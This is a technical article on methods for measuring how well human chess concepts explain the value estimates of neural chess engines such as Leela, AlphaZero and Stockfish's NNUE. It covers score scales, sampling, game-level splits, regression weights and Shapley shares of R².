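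Other estimates for Leela without search are similar or vaguer. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, who looked for signs of look-ahead in Leela, put its policy at perhaps 2400 on the international chess federation's scale but say this is tricky to estimate. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the policy of BT4, another Leela transformer, beat a player rated above 2100 by 5–0, which many players well below grandmaster strength could also do. Playing strength without search may also depend on familiar positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) write that the searchless transformer of Ruoss and colleagues drops closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-rank pieces shuffled.

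The networks play very strong chess without search, perhaps at grandmaster level in fast games, but they are clearly superhuman only with search. According to *CHSM8* (2026), engines that search are still "far stronger than any model without search" as of October 2026. To explain the evaluation that the superhuman player acts on, a study needs the value computed with search.

Search also narrows differences between networks. Without search, Leela-CF is 278 to 298 Elo points stronger than an older convolutional Leela network of about the same size. When Monroe and colleagues added search to both networks, the lead was 105 to 112 points. Elo differences from different kinds of matches aren't exactly comparable, but search seems to make up for much of the weaker network's shortcomings. The value after search may therefore depend less on the choice of network than the raw value does.

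### Reporting both on the same positions

The sensible practice is to fit the same labels to the raw and searched values of the same positions, and to report both R² scores along with the number of nodes searched. The R² from predicting the searched value with the raw value alone helps to interpret these scores. Leela can supply both values on the same −1 to +1 scale, whereas a Stockfish score must first be converted.

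The R² could be higher for either the raw value or the searched value. Suppose the raw value has a variance of 1 and the labels explain 70% of it. If the search adds corrections with a variance of 0.2, unrelated to the labels or the raw value, the labels explain 0.70/1.2, or 58%, of the searched value's variance. If the search instead removes errors that make up 0.2 of the raw value's variance and are unrelated to the labels, the labels explain 0.70/0.8, or 88%. Tactical positions should be closer to the first case. In quiet positions, averaging over many evaluations may do more to cancel the network's errors.

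No published study appears to have compared how well human concepts explain the network's own output with how well they explain an evaluation backed by search. McGrath and colleagues deliberately left search out to capture the "intuitive" side of AlphaZero's play. Pálsson and Björnsson compared two evaluations inside Stockfish, but both were static.

Computing search-backed evaluations would take little compute. McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions to fit their value regression and 30,000 to test it. Searching all of them at 800 nodes each would take 104 million evaluations. Monroe and colleagues measured about 20,000 evaluations per second for their convolutional Leela network on a modern graphics card. At that speed the job would take just under an hour and a half, or somewhat longer in practice because many short searches use the card less efficiently than one long one.

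## Choosing the scale and the positions

After choosing the labels and the target, researchers still have to decide on a unit for the value and a set of positions to include.

### Pawns, probabilities and expected results

Engines have traditionally expressed their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The unit dates from when an evaluation was mostly a material count, and it has no upper limit. Equal changes in the score also don't affect the likely result equally. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, a side one pawn down can usually hold the game, a side two down has mostly lost it, and being eleven down is no worse than being ten down.

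Stockfish's centipawns no longer measure pawns at all. The developers used to divide the engine's internal score by a fixed pawn value of 208. After NNUE arrived, the printed score at which Stockfish won half its games against itself drifted from 113 centipawns in June 2020 to 167 in July 2022, according to a commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022). The developers then fixed the meaning of the score instead: +1.00 is a 50% chance of winning. They estimate the probabilities of a win and a loss from the internal score $s$ with two S-shaped curves,

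$$W = \frac{1}{1+e^{(a-s)/b}}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1+e^{(a+s)/b}},$$

and count the rest as draws. Both $a$ and $b$ depend on the material left on the board, counted as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. *Stockfish WDL Calculator & Visualizer* gives the total for a full board as 78.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces the newest fit of these curves, which dates from 1 September 2026 and uses 109 million positions from two million games. With the published coefficients, $a$ is 283 for a full board and 344 for a material count of 17. At a count of 58 (for example, after the queens and a pair of pawns have come off), $a$ is about 304 and $b$ about 61. Until that day, the value of $a$ at this count was 385, so a position that showed 78 centipawns in August now shows about 100. The update did not change how Stockfish plays.

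Leela, whose developers shorten its name to Lc0, starts from probabilities and converts in the other direction. In version 0.25, Lc0 (2020) computed centipawns from the expected result $q$ as

$$cp = 90\tan(1.5637541897\,q).$$

The formula had changed before this, according to the release notes. A sample output line in Leela's documentation from about that time shows 33 centipawns next to win, draw and loss probabilities of 39.5%, 32.4% and 28.1%, for an expected result of 0.114. The formula above converts that result to 16 centipawns.

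Since then Leela has adopted Stockfish's convention. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Lc0, 2023) introduced a score called WDL_mu, in which +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, and Lc0's *Engine parameters* now lists it as the default. Converting this score back into $v$ also requires the draw rate. For example, a position with 50% wins, 45% draws and 5% losses has a $v$ of 0.45 and a score of +1.00. A position with 55% wins, 35% draws and 10% losses has the same $v$ but a higher score, because the chance of winning is above 50%.

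Researchers who start from centipawns often use a curve from the website Lichess. Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025), applies it to Stockfish's scores because centipawns are unbounded and engines represent forced mates by arbitrary large constants:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,cp}}$$

Spinnato's $p$ is White's expected score, counting a draw as half a point. Spinnato describes it as White's probability of winning, but it is 0.5 for a board with only the two kings, which is a draw. On the scale from −1 to +1 it becomes $2p - 1$, which equals tanh(0.184 *x*) for a lead of *x* pawns.

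The table shows the expected result that each conversion assigns to the same displayed score.

| Displayed score | Leela's 2020 formula | Lichess curve | Stockfish, September 2026 (material 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| +1 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| +3 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| +9 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Much of the disagreement comes from who is playing. Lichess fitted its curve to rapid games between people rated above 2300, who often fail to win with an extra pawn or two. Stockfish's curves describe Stockfish against an equal opponent, with a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, and it almost never fails to win with a two-pawn lead. The curves also differ in shape. Stockfish's expected result barely changes up to half a pawn, climbs steeply around one pawn and is flat again by two. A surrogate with a tanh output, like that of McGrath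 and colleagues, rises most steeply at zero, so it can't fit this shape.

Leela's own value doesn't need to be converted from centipawns, because the option UCI_ShowWDL makes the engine print its win, draw and loss probabilities directly, in thousandths. Other options can change these probabilities to simulate weaker players or a difference in rating, so those options need to stay at their defaults.

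### Two kinds of zero

Because the value estimate leaves out the chance of a draw, zero can mean that a draw is almost certain or that either player may well win. The final of the 17th Top Chess Engine Championship, between Leela and Stockfish, included an example of each. Leela Chess Zero describes game 53, a draw that Stockfish scored as 0.0 from move 22 onwards. Until move 50, Leela put the chance of a draw below one half and gave both sides solid winning chances. Game 71 was also a draw, and there Leela's probabilities showed that a draw was almost certain from early on.

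Stockfish's probabilities can't reflect this distinction because they depend only on the score and the material. At a score of 0.00 and a material count of 58, the September 2026 curves give every position a 98.7% chance of a draw. Leela's strongest networks of 2023 gave about a 58% chance of a draw even for the starting position, which is consistent with training on games that included deliberately random moves.

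The same thing happens away from zero. ChessEngineLab's *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* compares two positions that Stockfish scored at about −0.5. In one, from a 2021 game between Fabiano Caruana and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, White had given up a piece and three pawns, while Black had serious trouble developing. The post's sharpness score, which rises with Leela's probabilities of a win and a loss, was 1.8 for this position and 0.14 for the other.

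A surrogate that predicts $v$ scores no higher for distinguishing such positions. King safety might have a large effect on the draw rate and hardly any on the expected result, if exposed kings on both sides raise both players' winning chances equally. A study could test this by fitting the same labels to the draw probability as a second target, but it would need labels that add both sides' dangers instead of subtracting them.

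### Saturation

Handcrafted labels add up in pawns, while the expected result runs out of room. Suppose a lead of $x$ pawns produces a value of exactly

$$v = \tanh(0.3x).$$

Going from 0 to 3 pawns raises $v$ by 0.72, but going from 3 to 9, a step twice as large, raises it by only 0.27.

A straight line can't fit this. For five positions with material leads of −9, −3, 0, 3 and 9 pawns, the least-squares line has a slope of 0.123 per pawn, while the true slope near equality is 0.3. The line predicts 0.37 for a three-pawn lead, about half the real value, and 1.11 for a nine-pawn lead, which is better than a certain win. Its R² is 0.91, even though material completely determines the value here and a surrogate with a tanh output would reach an R² of 1. A reader could wrongly attribute the missing 9% to some unknown concept.

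The scale also affects how much each mistake lowers R². Suppose four positions have true scores of +9, +1, −1 and −9. One model predicts +7 and −7 for the lopsided positions and gets the close ones right. A second model gets the lopsided positions right but predicts −1 for +1 and +1 for −1, so it has the wrong side ahead in both close positions. Each model makes two errors of two pawns, so both have an R² of 0.95 on the pawn scale. After conversion with tanh(0.3*x*), the first model's R² rounds to 1.00 and the second's falls to 0.68.

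For a question about chess judgement, the expected result is a more sensible scale than raw centipawns, because it matters little whether an engine is winning by seven pawns or by nine. A few extreme scores can also dominate the variance in centipawns. Since version 16, Stockfish has reported about 200 pawns when its search reaches a position that its endgame tables list as won. If the other scores in a sample have a variance of 4 (in pawns squared), one such score in every thousand positions accounts for roughly 90% of the total variance.

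Researchers sometimes convert $v$ back to an unlimited scale with the inverse of tanh. A linear fit then suits labels measured in pawns, but the conversion magnifies tiny differences near certainty. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 becomes longer than the step from 0 to 0.8, and a value rounded to exactly 1 becomes infinite.

### Absolute and squared loss

Fitting a surrogate means choosing the weights that minimize either the sum of the squared errors or the sum of their absolute sizes. The two choices give different weights whenever the errors are lopsided.

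Suppose ten positions have identical labels, with the player to move a knight ahead. The network's value is 0.8 in nine of them and −0.6 in the tenth, where the opponent is about to win a queen. Any surrogate must give all ten the same prediction. Squared loss is smallest at the average, 0.66, and absolute loss at the median, 0.8. Someone who wants to know what a knight is usually worth would prefer the median, because the average mixes the knight's value with the risk of losing a queen.

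Something similar may explain why McGrath and colleagues switched to absolute loss after finding that squared loss systematically underestimated the piece weights. They don't explain the underestimation. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, tried both losses for Stockfish and found that squared loss gave only slightly lower piece values, all close to the textbook ones.

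R² is calculated from squared errors, so a model fitted with absolute loss is not optimised for the measure used to score it. In the example, predicting 0.8 gives a total squared error of 1.96, compared with 1.76 for 0.66. The difference is small, but researchers who want the highest share of variance their labels can explain should fit with squared loss. If they use absolute loss to get better weights, they can report the average absolute error next to R².

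### How the sample sets the answer

R² compares a model's errors with the spread of values in the sample, and the person who picks the positions controls that spread.

Suppose the value, on some unbounded scale, is the sum of three independent parts. Material contributes a variance of 9, the other labelled concepts contribute 1, and a remainder that no label captures contributes 3. If the surrogate gets both labelled parts exactly right,

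$$R^2 = \frac{9+1}{9+1+3} = \frac{10}{13} \approx 0.77.$$

Now keep only the positions in which material is level. Its variance drops to 0, and

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1+3} = 0.25.$$

The network and the labels are the same, and the typical error is still $\sqrt{3}$. Statisticians call this range restriction. It also works in reverse, so a sample with twice the spread in material, and therefore a variance of 36, gives 37/40, or 0.93.

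So "concepts explain 77%" and "concepts explain 25%" can both be correct for the same network. The 77% mostly reflects how easy it is to see that a side with an extra rook is winning. The 25% is closer to what a strong player would mean by the question, since material is level in many of the positions that require judgement. Reporting the typical error alongside R² would show that the unexplained part had not changed.

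The contrast is stronger on the bounded scale. When one side is far ahead, $v$ is close to 1 or −1 regardless of the rest of the position, which also shrinks the remainder. A sample with many lopsided positions therefore has a large spread in $v$ and small errors.

### Human games, self-play and puzzles

Collections of human games are the easiest source. McGrath and colleagues drew their positions from the ChessBase archive. They point out that if networks at different stages of training were tested on different kinds of positions, a change in the score could come from the positions rather than the networks, so a fixed set of human games is better for comparing them. However, AlphaZero never trained on such games. The level of play also matters. Masters usually resign soon after losing a piece, so their games contain fewer lopsided positions than those of beginners, who play on and make blunders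 in return. By the arithmetic above, beginners' games should produce the higher R² for material.

Engine self-play is closer to what the network learned from. Pálsson and Björnsson sampled positions from data generated by Leela. But self-play collections can be quite different from one another. AlphaZero picked its first thirty half-moves partly at random. Stockfish's testers often start from openings that already favour one side, because top engines otherwise draw nearly every game. In the data behind the September 2026 curves, half the positions come from games with a winner.

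Puzzles are the worst choice for measuring overall R², though they are useful for studying tactics. People select them for their surprising solutions, so the obvious features of the board are usually misleading. If the player to move wins in every puzzle, the search-backed values also have almost no spread. If those values have a variance of 0.01 and the surrogate's mean squared error is 0.02, R² is −1, even though the typical error is only 0.14.

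Another technical drawback of puzzles is that they usually come as a single position, without the seven earlier ones that the network takes as input. According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, Leela makes up the missing history by default. A database of complete games supplies the real history.

### Quiet positions and game phases

Many researchers will want to leave out positions with a check or a capture pending, since static labels describe them badly. This filter changes both the unexplained variance and the variance due to material. In the example above, if tactics account for 2 of the remainder's 3 units of variance, removing the tactical positions raises R² from 10/13 to 10/11, or 0.91. But quiet positions tend to be more balanced. If the filter also cuts the variance due to material from 9 to 4, R² is 5/6, or 0.83. A comparison between quiet and tactical positions is hard to interpret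 unless both groups have a similar spread of material.

The mix of game phases matters because one set of weights is fitted to all of them. Pálsson and Björnsson found that the other pieces lose value relative to a pawn as the game goes on, both in NNUE and in the handcrafted evaluation. Suppose an extra pawn is worth 0.1 in the middlegame and 0.3 in the endgame, and the sample contains equal numbers of both, with one side always exactly a pawn ahead. The best single weight is 0.2, which is off by 0.1 in every position, and R² is 0.80. Using a separate weight for each phase raises R² to 1. In a sample with nine middlegames to every endgame, the single weight would be 0.12, and a reader might conclude that pawns have little effect on the network's evaluation.

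Stockfish's labels already blend a middlegame and an endgame score, so they absorb part of this problem. Plain piece counts don't.

### Neighbouring positions from one game

Two successive positions in a game differ by one move, so their labels are nearly the same and their values usually are too. McGrath and colleagues mention that AlphaZero's own training used at most about 30 positions per game on average, because using more positions this similar might have led to overfitting.

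Similarity between positions from the same game can also spoil a test set. Suppose the position after White's 24th move is in the training set and the one after the 25th is in the test set. White has a long-term attack that no label captures, so the network values both positions at 0.6, while the labels suggest 0.1. A flexible model can memorise that this unusual combination of mobility, king safety and pawn structure goes with 0.6. It then predicts the test position's value correctly without having learned anything about attacks.

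For example, suppose the labels account for 60% of the variance in $v$, and another 30% comes from a component that no label explains but that all positions from one game share. The R² from the labels alone is 0.6, but a model that uses features that identify which game a test position came from could reach 0.9.

Removing exact duplicates doesn't help, because neighbouring positions are not duplicates. It may also miss some duplicates. McGrath and colleagues compared positions by their FEN strings, the standard one-line notation. A full FEN string ends with two move counters, so if they compared full strings, the same board reached one move later would count as new.

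They then divided the remaining positions at random, without keeping games together. The 100,000 training positions came from 100,000 games, about one per game, so at least 60% of the test positions should come from a game that also supplied a training position. Far fewer would have a close neighbour in the training set. In a game of 80 positions, the chance that a training position lies within two half-moves of a given test position is about 5%. Their surrogate for the Stockfish concepts also had only six weights and a constant, too few to memorise games, so leakage probably had little effect on that regression. The risk would be much greater for a large neural network or a set of decision trees fitted to dozens of labels, with many positions per game.

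Assigning whole games to the training, validation or test set before drawing any positions ensures that no test position comes from the same game as a training position. Different games can still share positions, since thousands of them begin with the same ten moves, so it also helps to skip the opening or to put all games with the same opening moves in the same set. Error margins should also come from resampling whole games, because fifty positions from one game contain much less information than fifty from different games.

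### What to report

- The exact engine version and network, the score type, and any conversion formula with its coefficients. "Stockfish centipawns" is ambiguous even within 2026, because Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) records another change of the constant in January, from 377 to 385.
- What happened to forced mates, endgame-table wins and values that round to ±1.
- The form of the surrogate (straight line or tanh), the loss used to fit it, and the typical error in units of $v$ next to R².
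- The variance of $v$ in the sample and the share of positions with level material, with a separate R² for those positions.
- Where the games came from, how strong the players were, and whether the network received the real move history.
- Every filter and the share of positions it removed, plus the mix of game phases.
- The number of positions per game, the rule for duplicates, and whether the split kept games whole.

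## Fitting a linear model and dividing credit among correlated concepts

Each position in the sample is now a row in a table, with one column per concept label and one for the network's value estimate. Fitting a linear model to this table takes seconds. The total R² is fairly easy to interpret, since overlap between labels doesn't distort it. Dividing that total between material and mobility is much harder, because the two tend to rise and fall together.

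### The procedure

1. Put whole games into a training, a validation or a test set before taking positions from them.
2. Standardise every label by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the training set. This puts a mobility score in centipawns and a yes/no label on the same scale. McGrath and colleagues divided their six Stockfish labels by their standard deviations for this reason.
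3. Fit the weights by ordinary least squares. If the value is standardised too, the solution depends only on correlations: $w = C^{-1}r$, where $C$ holds the correlations among the labels and $r$ holds each label's correlation with the value. A surrogate with a tanh output has no such formula, so the computer has to search for the weights step by step.
4. If there are many labels, add a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$ to the mean squared error, and the validation games determine $\lambda$.
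5. Calculate R² on the test games without refitting anything.
6. Bootstrap by game. Draw as many games as the set contains, with replacement, then refit the model and recalculate every number. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an error margin. Training and test games need separate draws, or copies of one game could end up in both.

### Reading a standardised weight

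Suppose the labels are material and mobility, and they correlate 0.8 with each other. Material correlates 0.7 with the network's value and mobility 0.6. (These figures are invented.) With two labels, the formula in step 3 becomes

$$w_{\text{mat}} = \frac{0.7 - 0.8 \times 0.6}{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.61, \qquad w_{\text{mob}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.11.$$

Multiplying each unrounded weight by the label's correlation with the value and adding the results gives an R² of 0.494.

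The weight of 0.61 means that if two positions have the same mobility but differ by one standard deviation in material, the model's predictions for them differ by 0.61 standard deviations of the value. If the value has a standard deviation of 0.5, that is about 0.31 on the scale from −1 to +1. The same-mobility condition is important because such positions tend to have similar material too. The standard deviation of material among them is only 0.6 times that in the whole sample.

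It is tempting to read 0.61 and 0.11 as shares of the evaluation, but they aren't shares of anything. The variance of the model's predictions is

$$w_{\text{mat}}^2 + w_{\text{mob}}^2 + 2\,w_{\text{mat}}\,w_{\text{mob}} \times 0.8 = 0.373 + 0.012 + 0.109 = 0.494.$$

The last term belongs to both labels. If their correlation were zero, it would vanish, and each squared weight would be that label's share of the variance. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, starts from the same formula for any number of variables and points out that when they are correlated, there is no one obvious way to divide the variance among them.

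Standardised weights also depend on how common a feature is. A yes/no label that is true in 1% of positions has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the feature adds 0.5 to the value whenever it is present, and the value's standard deviation is 0.5, the standardised weight is only 0.1. The weight combines the feature's effect with its frequency, so a feature that decides games can get a small weight because it is rare.

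### Why chess labels overlap

An extra rook attacks squares of its own, so the side ahead in material usually has more mobility too. It also has one more piece to make threats with. Stockfish's formulas add further overlaps, for example by including the mobility difference in king safety.

In games between masters, a player who is a pawn down and hasn't resigned often has active pieces in return. A sample with many gambits could therefore show a weaker correlation between material and mobility than a sample of beginners' games, or even a negative one.

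Correlated labels can produce weights with surprising signs. Suppose mobility correlates 0.5 with the value instead of 0.6, and everything else stays the same. The weights are now 0.83 for material and −0.17 for mobility. Positions with more mobility still have higher values on average, but among positions with equal material, those with more mobility tend to have lower values. A reader could mistake the negative weight for a general penalty on active pieces. The weight turns negative when mobility's correlation with the value drops below 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, the correlation it would have if it were related to the value only through material.

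McGrath and colleagues found a small negative weight for imbalance in their regression on AlphaZero. Stockfish computes both imbalance and material from the pieces on the board, so the negative weight is poor evidence that AlphaZero undervalues the bishop pair.

### The variance inflation factor

The usual diagnostic for collinearity is the variance inflation factor, or VIF. To get it for label $j$, regress that label on all the others and insert the resulting R², written $R_j^2$, into

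$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}.$$

A label uncorrelated with the others has a VIF of 1. In the example, both labels have a VIF of 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.78, so the standard error of each weight is $\sqrt{2.78}$, or 1.67, times as large as it would be if the labels were uncorrelated. Textbooks often treat a VIF above 5 or 10 as a warning.

The VIF can detect overlaps that a table of pairwise correlations misses. For example, any two of White's mobility score, Black's mobility score and the difference between them determine the third exactly. A regression with all three would have infinite VIFs and no unique set of weights, so it can include only two of them.

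A large sample reduces the noise in the weights, but they still depend on which positions are chosen. With 100,000 independent positions, the standard error of each weight in the example is only about 0.004. With two labels, however, a change in one label's correlation with the value changes that label's weight by the VIF times as much, so the drop in mobility's correlation from 0.6 to 0.5 took its weight from 0.11 to −0.17. Two studies with different game collections could easily differ by that much, even if both had small standard errors.

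A ridge penalty makes the weights steadier by pulling those of correlated labels towards each other. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights in the original example become 0.51 and 0.18, while R² only falls from 0.494 to 0.490. Quite different weights can thus predict the value almost equally well, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the weights are meaningful. A penalty on the weights' absolute sizes, which McGrath and colleagues used for their probes, can set a weight to exactly zero. A label dropped in this way may still be informative if a correlated label predicts the value slightly better.

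### Order of entry and unique contributions

A researcher can add the labels one at a time and measure how much each one raises R², instead of interpreting the weights. But the increase credited to each label depends on the order in which the labels are added.

| Order | Gain from material | Gain from mobility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material first | 0.490 | 0.004 | 0.494 |
| Mobility first | 0.134 | 0.360 | 0.494 |

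The label entered first gets all the credit for the overlap. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls this a "first come first serve system". A researcher could report that mobility explains 36% of the variance if it is entered first, or 0.4% if it is entered second.

A label's gain when it enters last is its unique contribution, which is how much R² would fall if the researcher removed that label and refitted the model. For standardised labels it equals the squared weight divided by the VIF, so material's is 0.373/2.78 = 0.134 and mobility's is 0.004. Together they make up 0.139 of the total R² of 0.494. Either label could explain the remaining 0.356 without the other, so 72% of the variance the model explains in this example can't be credited to one label in particular.

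The shared part can even be negative. In a sample full of gambits, for example, material and mobility might correlate −0.3 with each other, and 0.5 and 0.4 with the value. R² is then 0.58, but the unique contributions are 0.42 and 0.33, which add up to more than the total. This happens because a model with only one of the labels understates that label's effect.

### Shapley shares

A concept's Shapley share is its contribution averaged over all possible orders of adding the concepts. In the example there are only two orders, so material gets (0.490 + 0.134)/2 = 0.312 and mobility gets (0.360 + 0.004)/2 = 0.182. These shares add up to 0.494.

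The idea comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the labels and the winnings are R². With $p$ labels, the share of label $j$ is

$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\Big(R^2(S \cup \{j\}) - R^2(S)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over every set $S$ of other labels, including the empty one. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the labels in $S$ come before $j$.

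Statisticians arrived at this several times. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) traces it to a 1980 textbook in which Lindeman, Merenda and Gold averaged over orders without mentioning Shapley. *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (Lipovetsky and Conklin, 2001), which Pálsson and Björnsson cite for their chess study, used Shapley's framework explicitly. Lipovetsky and Conklin wanted a remedy for collinearity, which they say biases the weights and makes useful variables contribute negatively to R². In fact, correlated labels make least-squares weights less certain but don't bias them. You can get a negative contribution if, for example, you multiply each label's weight by its correlation with the value. In the case where mobility's weight was −0.17, this gives material 0.583 and mobility −0.083 of an R² of 0.5. Grömping rejects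 that method because a negative share of variance makes no sense.

*Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) cites a proof that only the Shapley division has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the total R², two labels that always add the same amount get equal shares, and a label's share can't fall if the R² it adds is at least as large as before in every order of adding the labels.

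### Calculating the shares

The thirteen terms of Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation can enter the regression in about 6.2 billion orders. But a term's gain depends only on which terms came before it, not on their order, so 8,192 regressions are enough, one for each subset. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, consider exact calculation impractical beyond about ten variables. Thirteen should still be manageable, because the R² of every subset on the training data can be calculated from a single table of correlations. Exact calculation would be infeasible for the 116 custom labels of McGrath and colleagues, which have about 8 × 10³⁴ subsets.

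The alternative is to sample a moderate number of random orders and average over them, which *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) credits to Lipovetsky and Conklin. For each order, the program starts with no labels, adds them one by one, and records how much R² rises each time. The average rise for a label estimates its share. Pálsson and Björnsson also used sampling.

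In the two-label example, the gain credited to material is either 0.490 or 0.134, depending on the order, so an estimate from a single random order is off by 0.178 from the average of the two. Averaging over 1,000 random orders reduces the standard error to about 0.006. More labels require more regressions per order, but Bell and colleagues describe a matrix factorisation that handles a whole order in about the time of one regression.

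However few orders the program samples, the estimated shares add up to the right total, because the gains within each order do:

$$\big(R^2(1) - R^2(0)\big) + \big(R^2(2) - R^2(1)\big) + \dots + \big(R^2(p) - R^2(p-1)\big) = R^2(p) - R^2(0).$$

Here $R^2(k)$ is the score after $k$ labels, and the intermediate scores cancel out. This makes a published table easy to check. Pálsson and Björnsson's shares for the handcrafted evaluation add up to 1.000, as they should, since that evaluation is the sum of its terms.

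The shares add up to exactly R² only if the model without labels, the empty model, has an R² of zero. Otherwise, Acemoglu and colleagues show, they add up to the full model's R² minus the empty model's. On held-out games, the empty model's R² is slightly below zero because it predicts the training average, which differs slightly from the held-out average. Fitting with absolute loss, as McGrath and colleagues did, can push it further below zero because the empty model then predicts the training median.

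Shares can also be negative on held-out data. In an example from Bell and colleagues with three correlated variables, 50 training cases and 50 test cases, the shares are 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14, which sum to 0.92. The third variable predicts worse than a model with no variables when it enters first, with an R² of −0.43, and adds almost nothing when it enters last. With tens of thousands of test positions, negative shares should be very small, and a large one would suggest a mistake or a mismatch between the training and test games.

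Fryer and colleagues derive a formula for the shares' error margins that avoids the bootstrap, but it assumes independent observations, so it suits samples with one position per game. Grömping mentions simulations in which bootstrap intervals missed the true share up to about twice as often as they should, so a 95% interval may be closer to a 90% one.

These shares also differ from the better-known SHAP values. A Shapley share of R² measures how much a label helps to predict the value across the whole sample, while SHAP uses Shapley's formula to explain a single prediction. Spinnato applies SHAP to individual chess positions, with the pieces as the players in the formula. In a drawn position with two white rooks against a black queen, each rook gets +0.28 and the queen −0.56, indicating which side each piece helps there.

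### Credit for information that another label carries

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) object that a variable can have a large Shapley share even if the outcome doesn't depend on it. In the two-label example, if mobility's correlation with the value is exactly 0.56, mobility predicts the value only through its correlation with material. Its weight and unique contribution are both 0, but its Shapley share is 0.157, almost a third of the total R² of 0.49. All of this credit comes from the ordering in which mobility enters the model before material.

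Grömping's formula for two variables shows where the credit comes from. In the original example, material's share is

$$w_{\text{mat}}^2 + 0.8\,w_{\text{mat}}\,w_{\text{mob}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_{\text{mob}}^2 - w_{\text{mat}}^2\big) \times 0.8^2 = 0.3735 + 0.0543 - 0.1156 = 0.3122.$$

The middle term is half of the overlap, which seems fair. The last term moves credit from the label with the larger weight to the other label, and it grows with the square of their correlation.

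Duplicate labels cause a related problem. If a researcher adds an exact copy of the mobility label, it adds no information, so R² stays at 0.494. But the two copies get 0.121 each, so mobility's combined share rises from 0.182 to 0.241, and material's falls from 0.312 to 0.253. A list with ten variants of king safety will therefore make king safety look more important. Researchers can prevent this by grouping related labels and adding each group to the model as a block.

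Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values take much more computation than unique contributions and offer little beyond them. They recommend a version of the unique contribution that divides out the overlap, which in a linear model gives the squared weight. They also question why a label's performance in poor models that leave out most of the other labels should matter, and what a Shapley value of, say, 7.2 would mean. The last objection is weaker here because R² has a fixed scale, so a share of 0.182 is 18.2% of the variance in the network's value.

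Grömping defends Shapley shares by arguing that a weight of zero doesn't prove a variable has no influence. Suppose the network's evaluation depended only on mobility and threats. Material would then have a weight of zero, but an extra rook would still raise the evaluation by adding to both, so it would be odd to say that material explained nothing. If the evaluation instead depended only on material, and mobility was merely correlated with it, zero would be the right share for mobility. Correlations alone can't always distinguish these cases, and Grömping sees the way Shapley shares even out credit among correlated variables as a precaution against choosing the wrong one.

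That is a good reason not to give a label zero credit just because its weight is zero, but it doesn't justify reading 0.182 as a measure of how much the network uses mobility. The Shapley share is a reasonable convention for dividing an overlap that the data don't divide, and other conventions give different results. Grömping also examines a weighted average over orders, proposed by Barry Feldman, which always gives a label with zero weight a share of zero. It would give material 0.479 and mobility 0.016. Its estimates vary more from sample to sample when the variables are positively correlated. *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R* introduces Grömping's package for the programming language R, which calculates both.

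Unlike most users of these methods, chess researchers can experiment on what they study. They can move a rook to a more active square without changing the material, then run the network again. But McGrath and colleagues warn that concepts are hard to change separately. For example, if a queen under attack is pinned to its king, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check.

### Which measure answers which question

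| Question | Measure | Material | Mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the label predict the value on its own? | Squared correlation | 0.490 | 0.360 |
| How does the prediction change if only this label rises by one standard deviation? | Standardised weight | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| How much worse would the model be without the label? | Unique contribution | 0.134 | 0.004 |
| How can the total be divided without favouring any order? | Shapley share | 0.312 | 0.182 |

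The total R² on held-out games is enough to measure how much human concepts explain altogether, and it stays the same however the credit is divided. A study that ranks the concepts should report at least their unique contributions and Shapley shares. If both are large for a label, the label matters to the prediction and nothing else on the list can replace it. If only the Shapley share is large, as for mobility here, the label may be important or may only be correlated with something that is.

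## What the published regressions found

Only two published studies appear to have fitted human concepts to a leading chess network's evaluation in the way described above. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero and published the weights but no R². Pálsson and Björnsson studied NNUE, Stockfish's network, in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. They report that the thirteen handcrafted terms explain slightly less than half of the variance in NNUE's score, but their Shapley shares for the same terms add up to three quarters.

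### Piece values in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps using only its own games, saved copies of the network along the way and fitted a separate surrogate to the raw value of each copy. The simplest surrogate used only the five differences in piece counts. By 128,000 steps, its weights, divided by the weight of a pawn, had come close to the values beginners learn: 3 for a knight or a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

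This result gives the pieces' values relative to one another. Those relative values would be the same whether material explained 80% or 20% of the variance in AlphaZero's evaluation, as long as the rest of the evaluation was unrelated to the piece counts.

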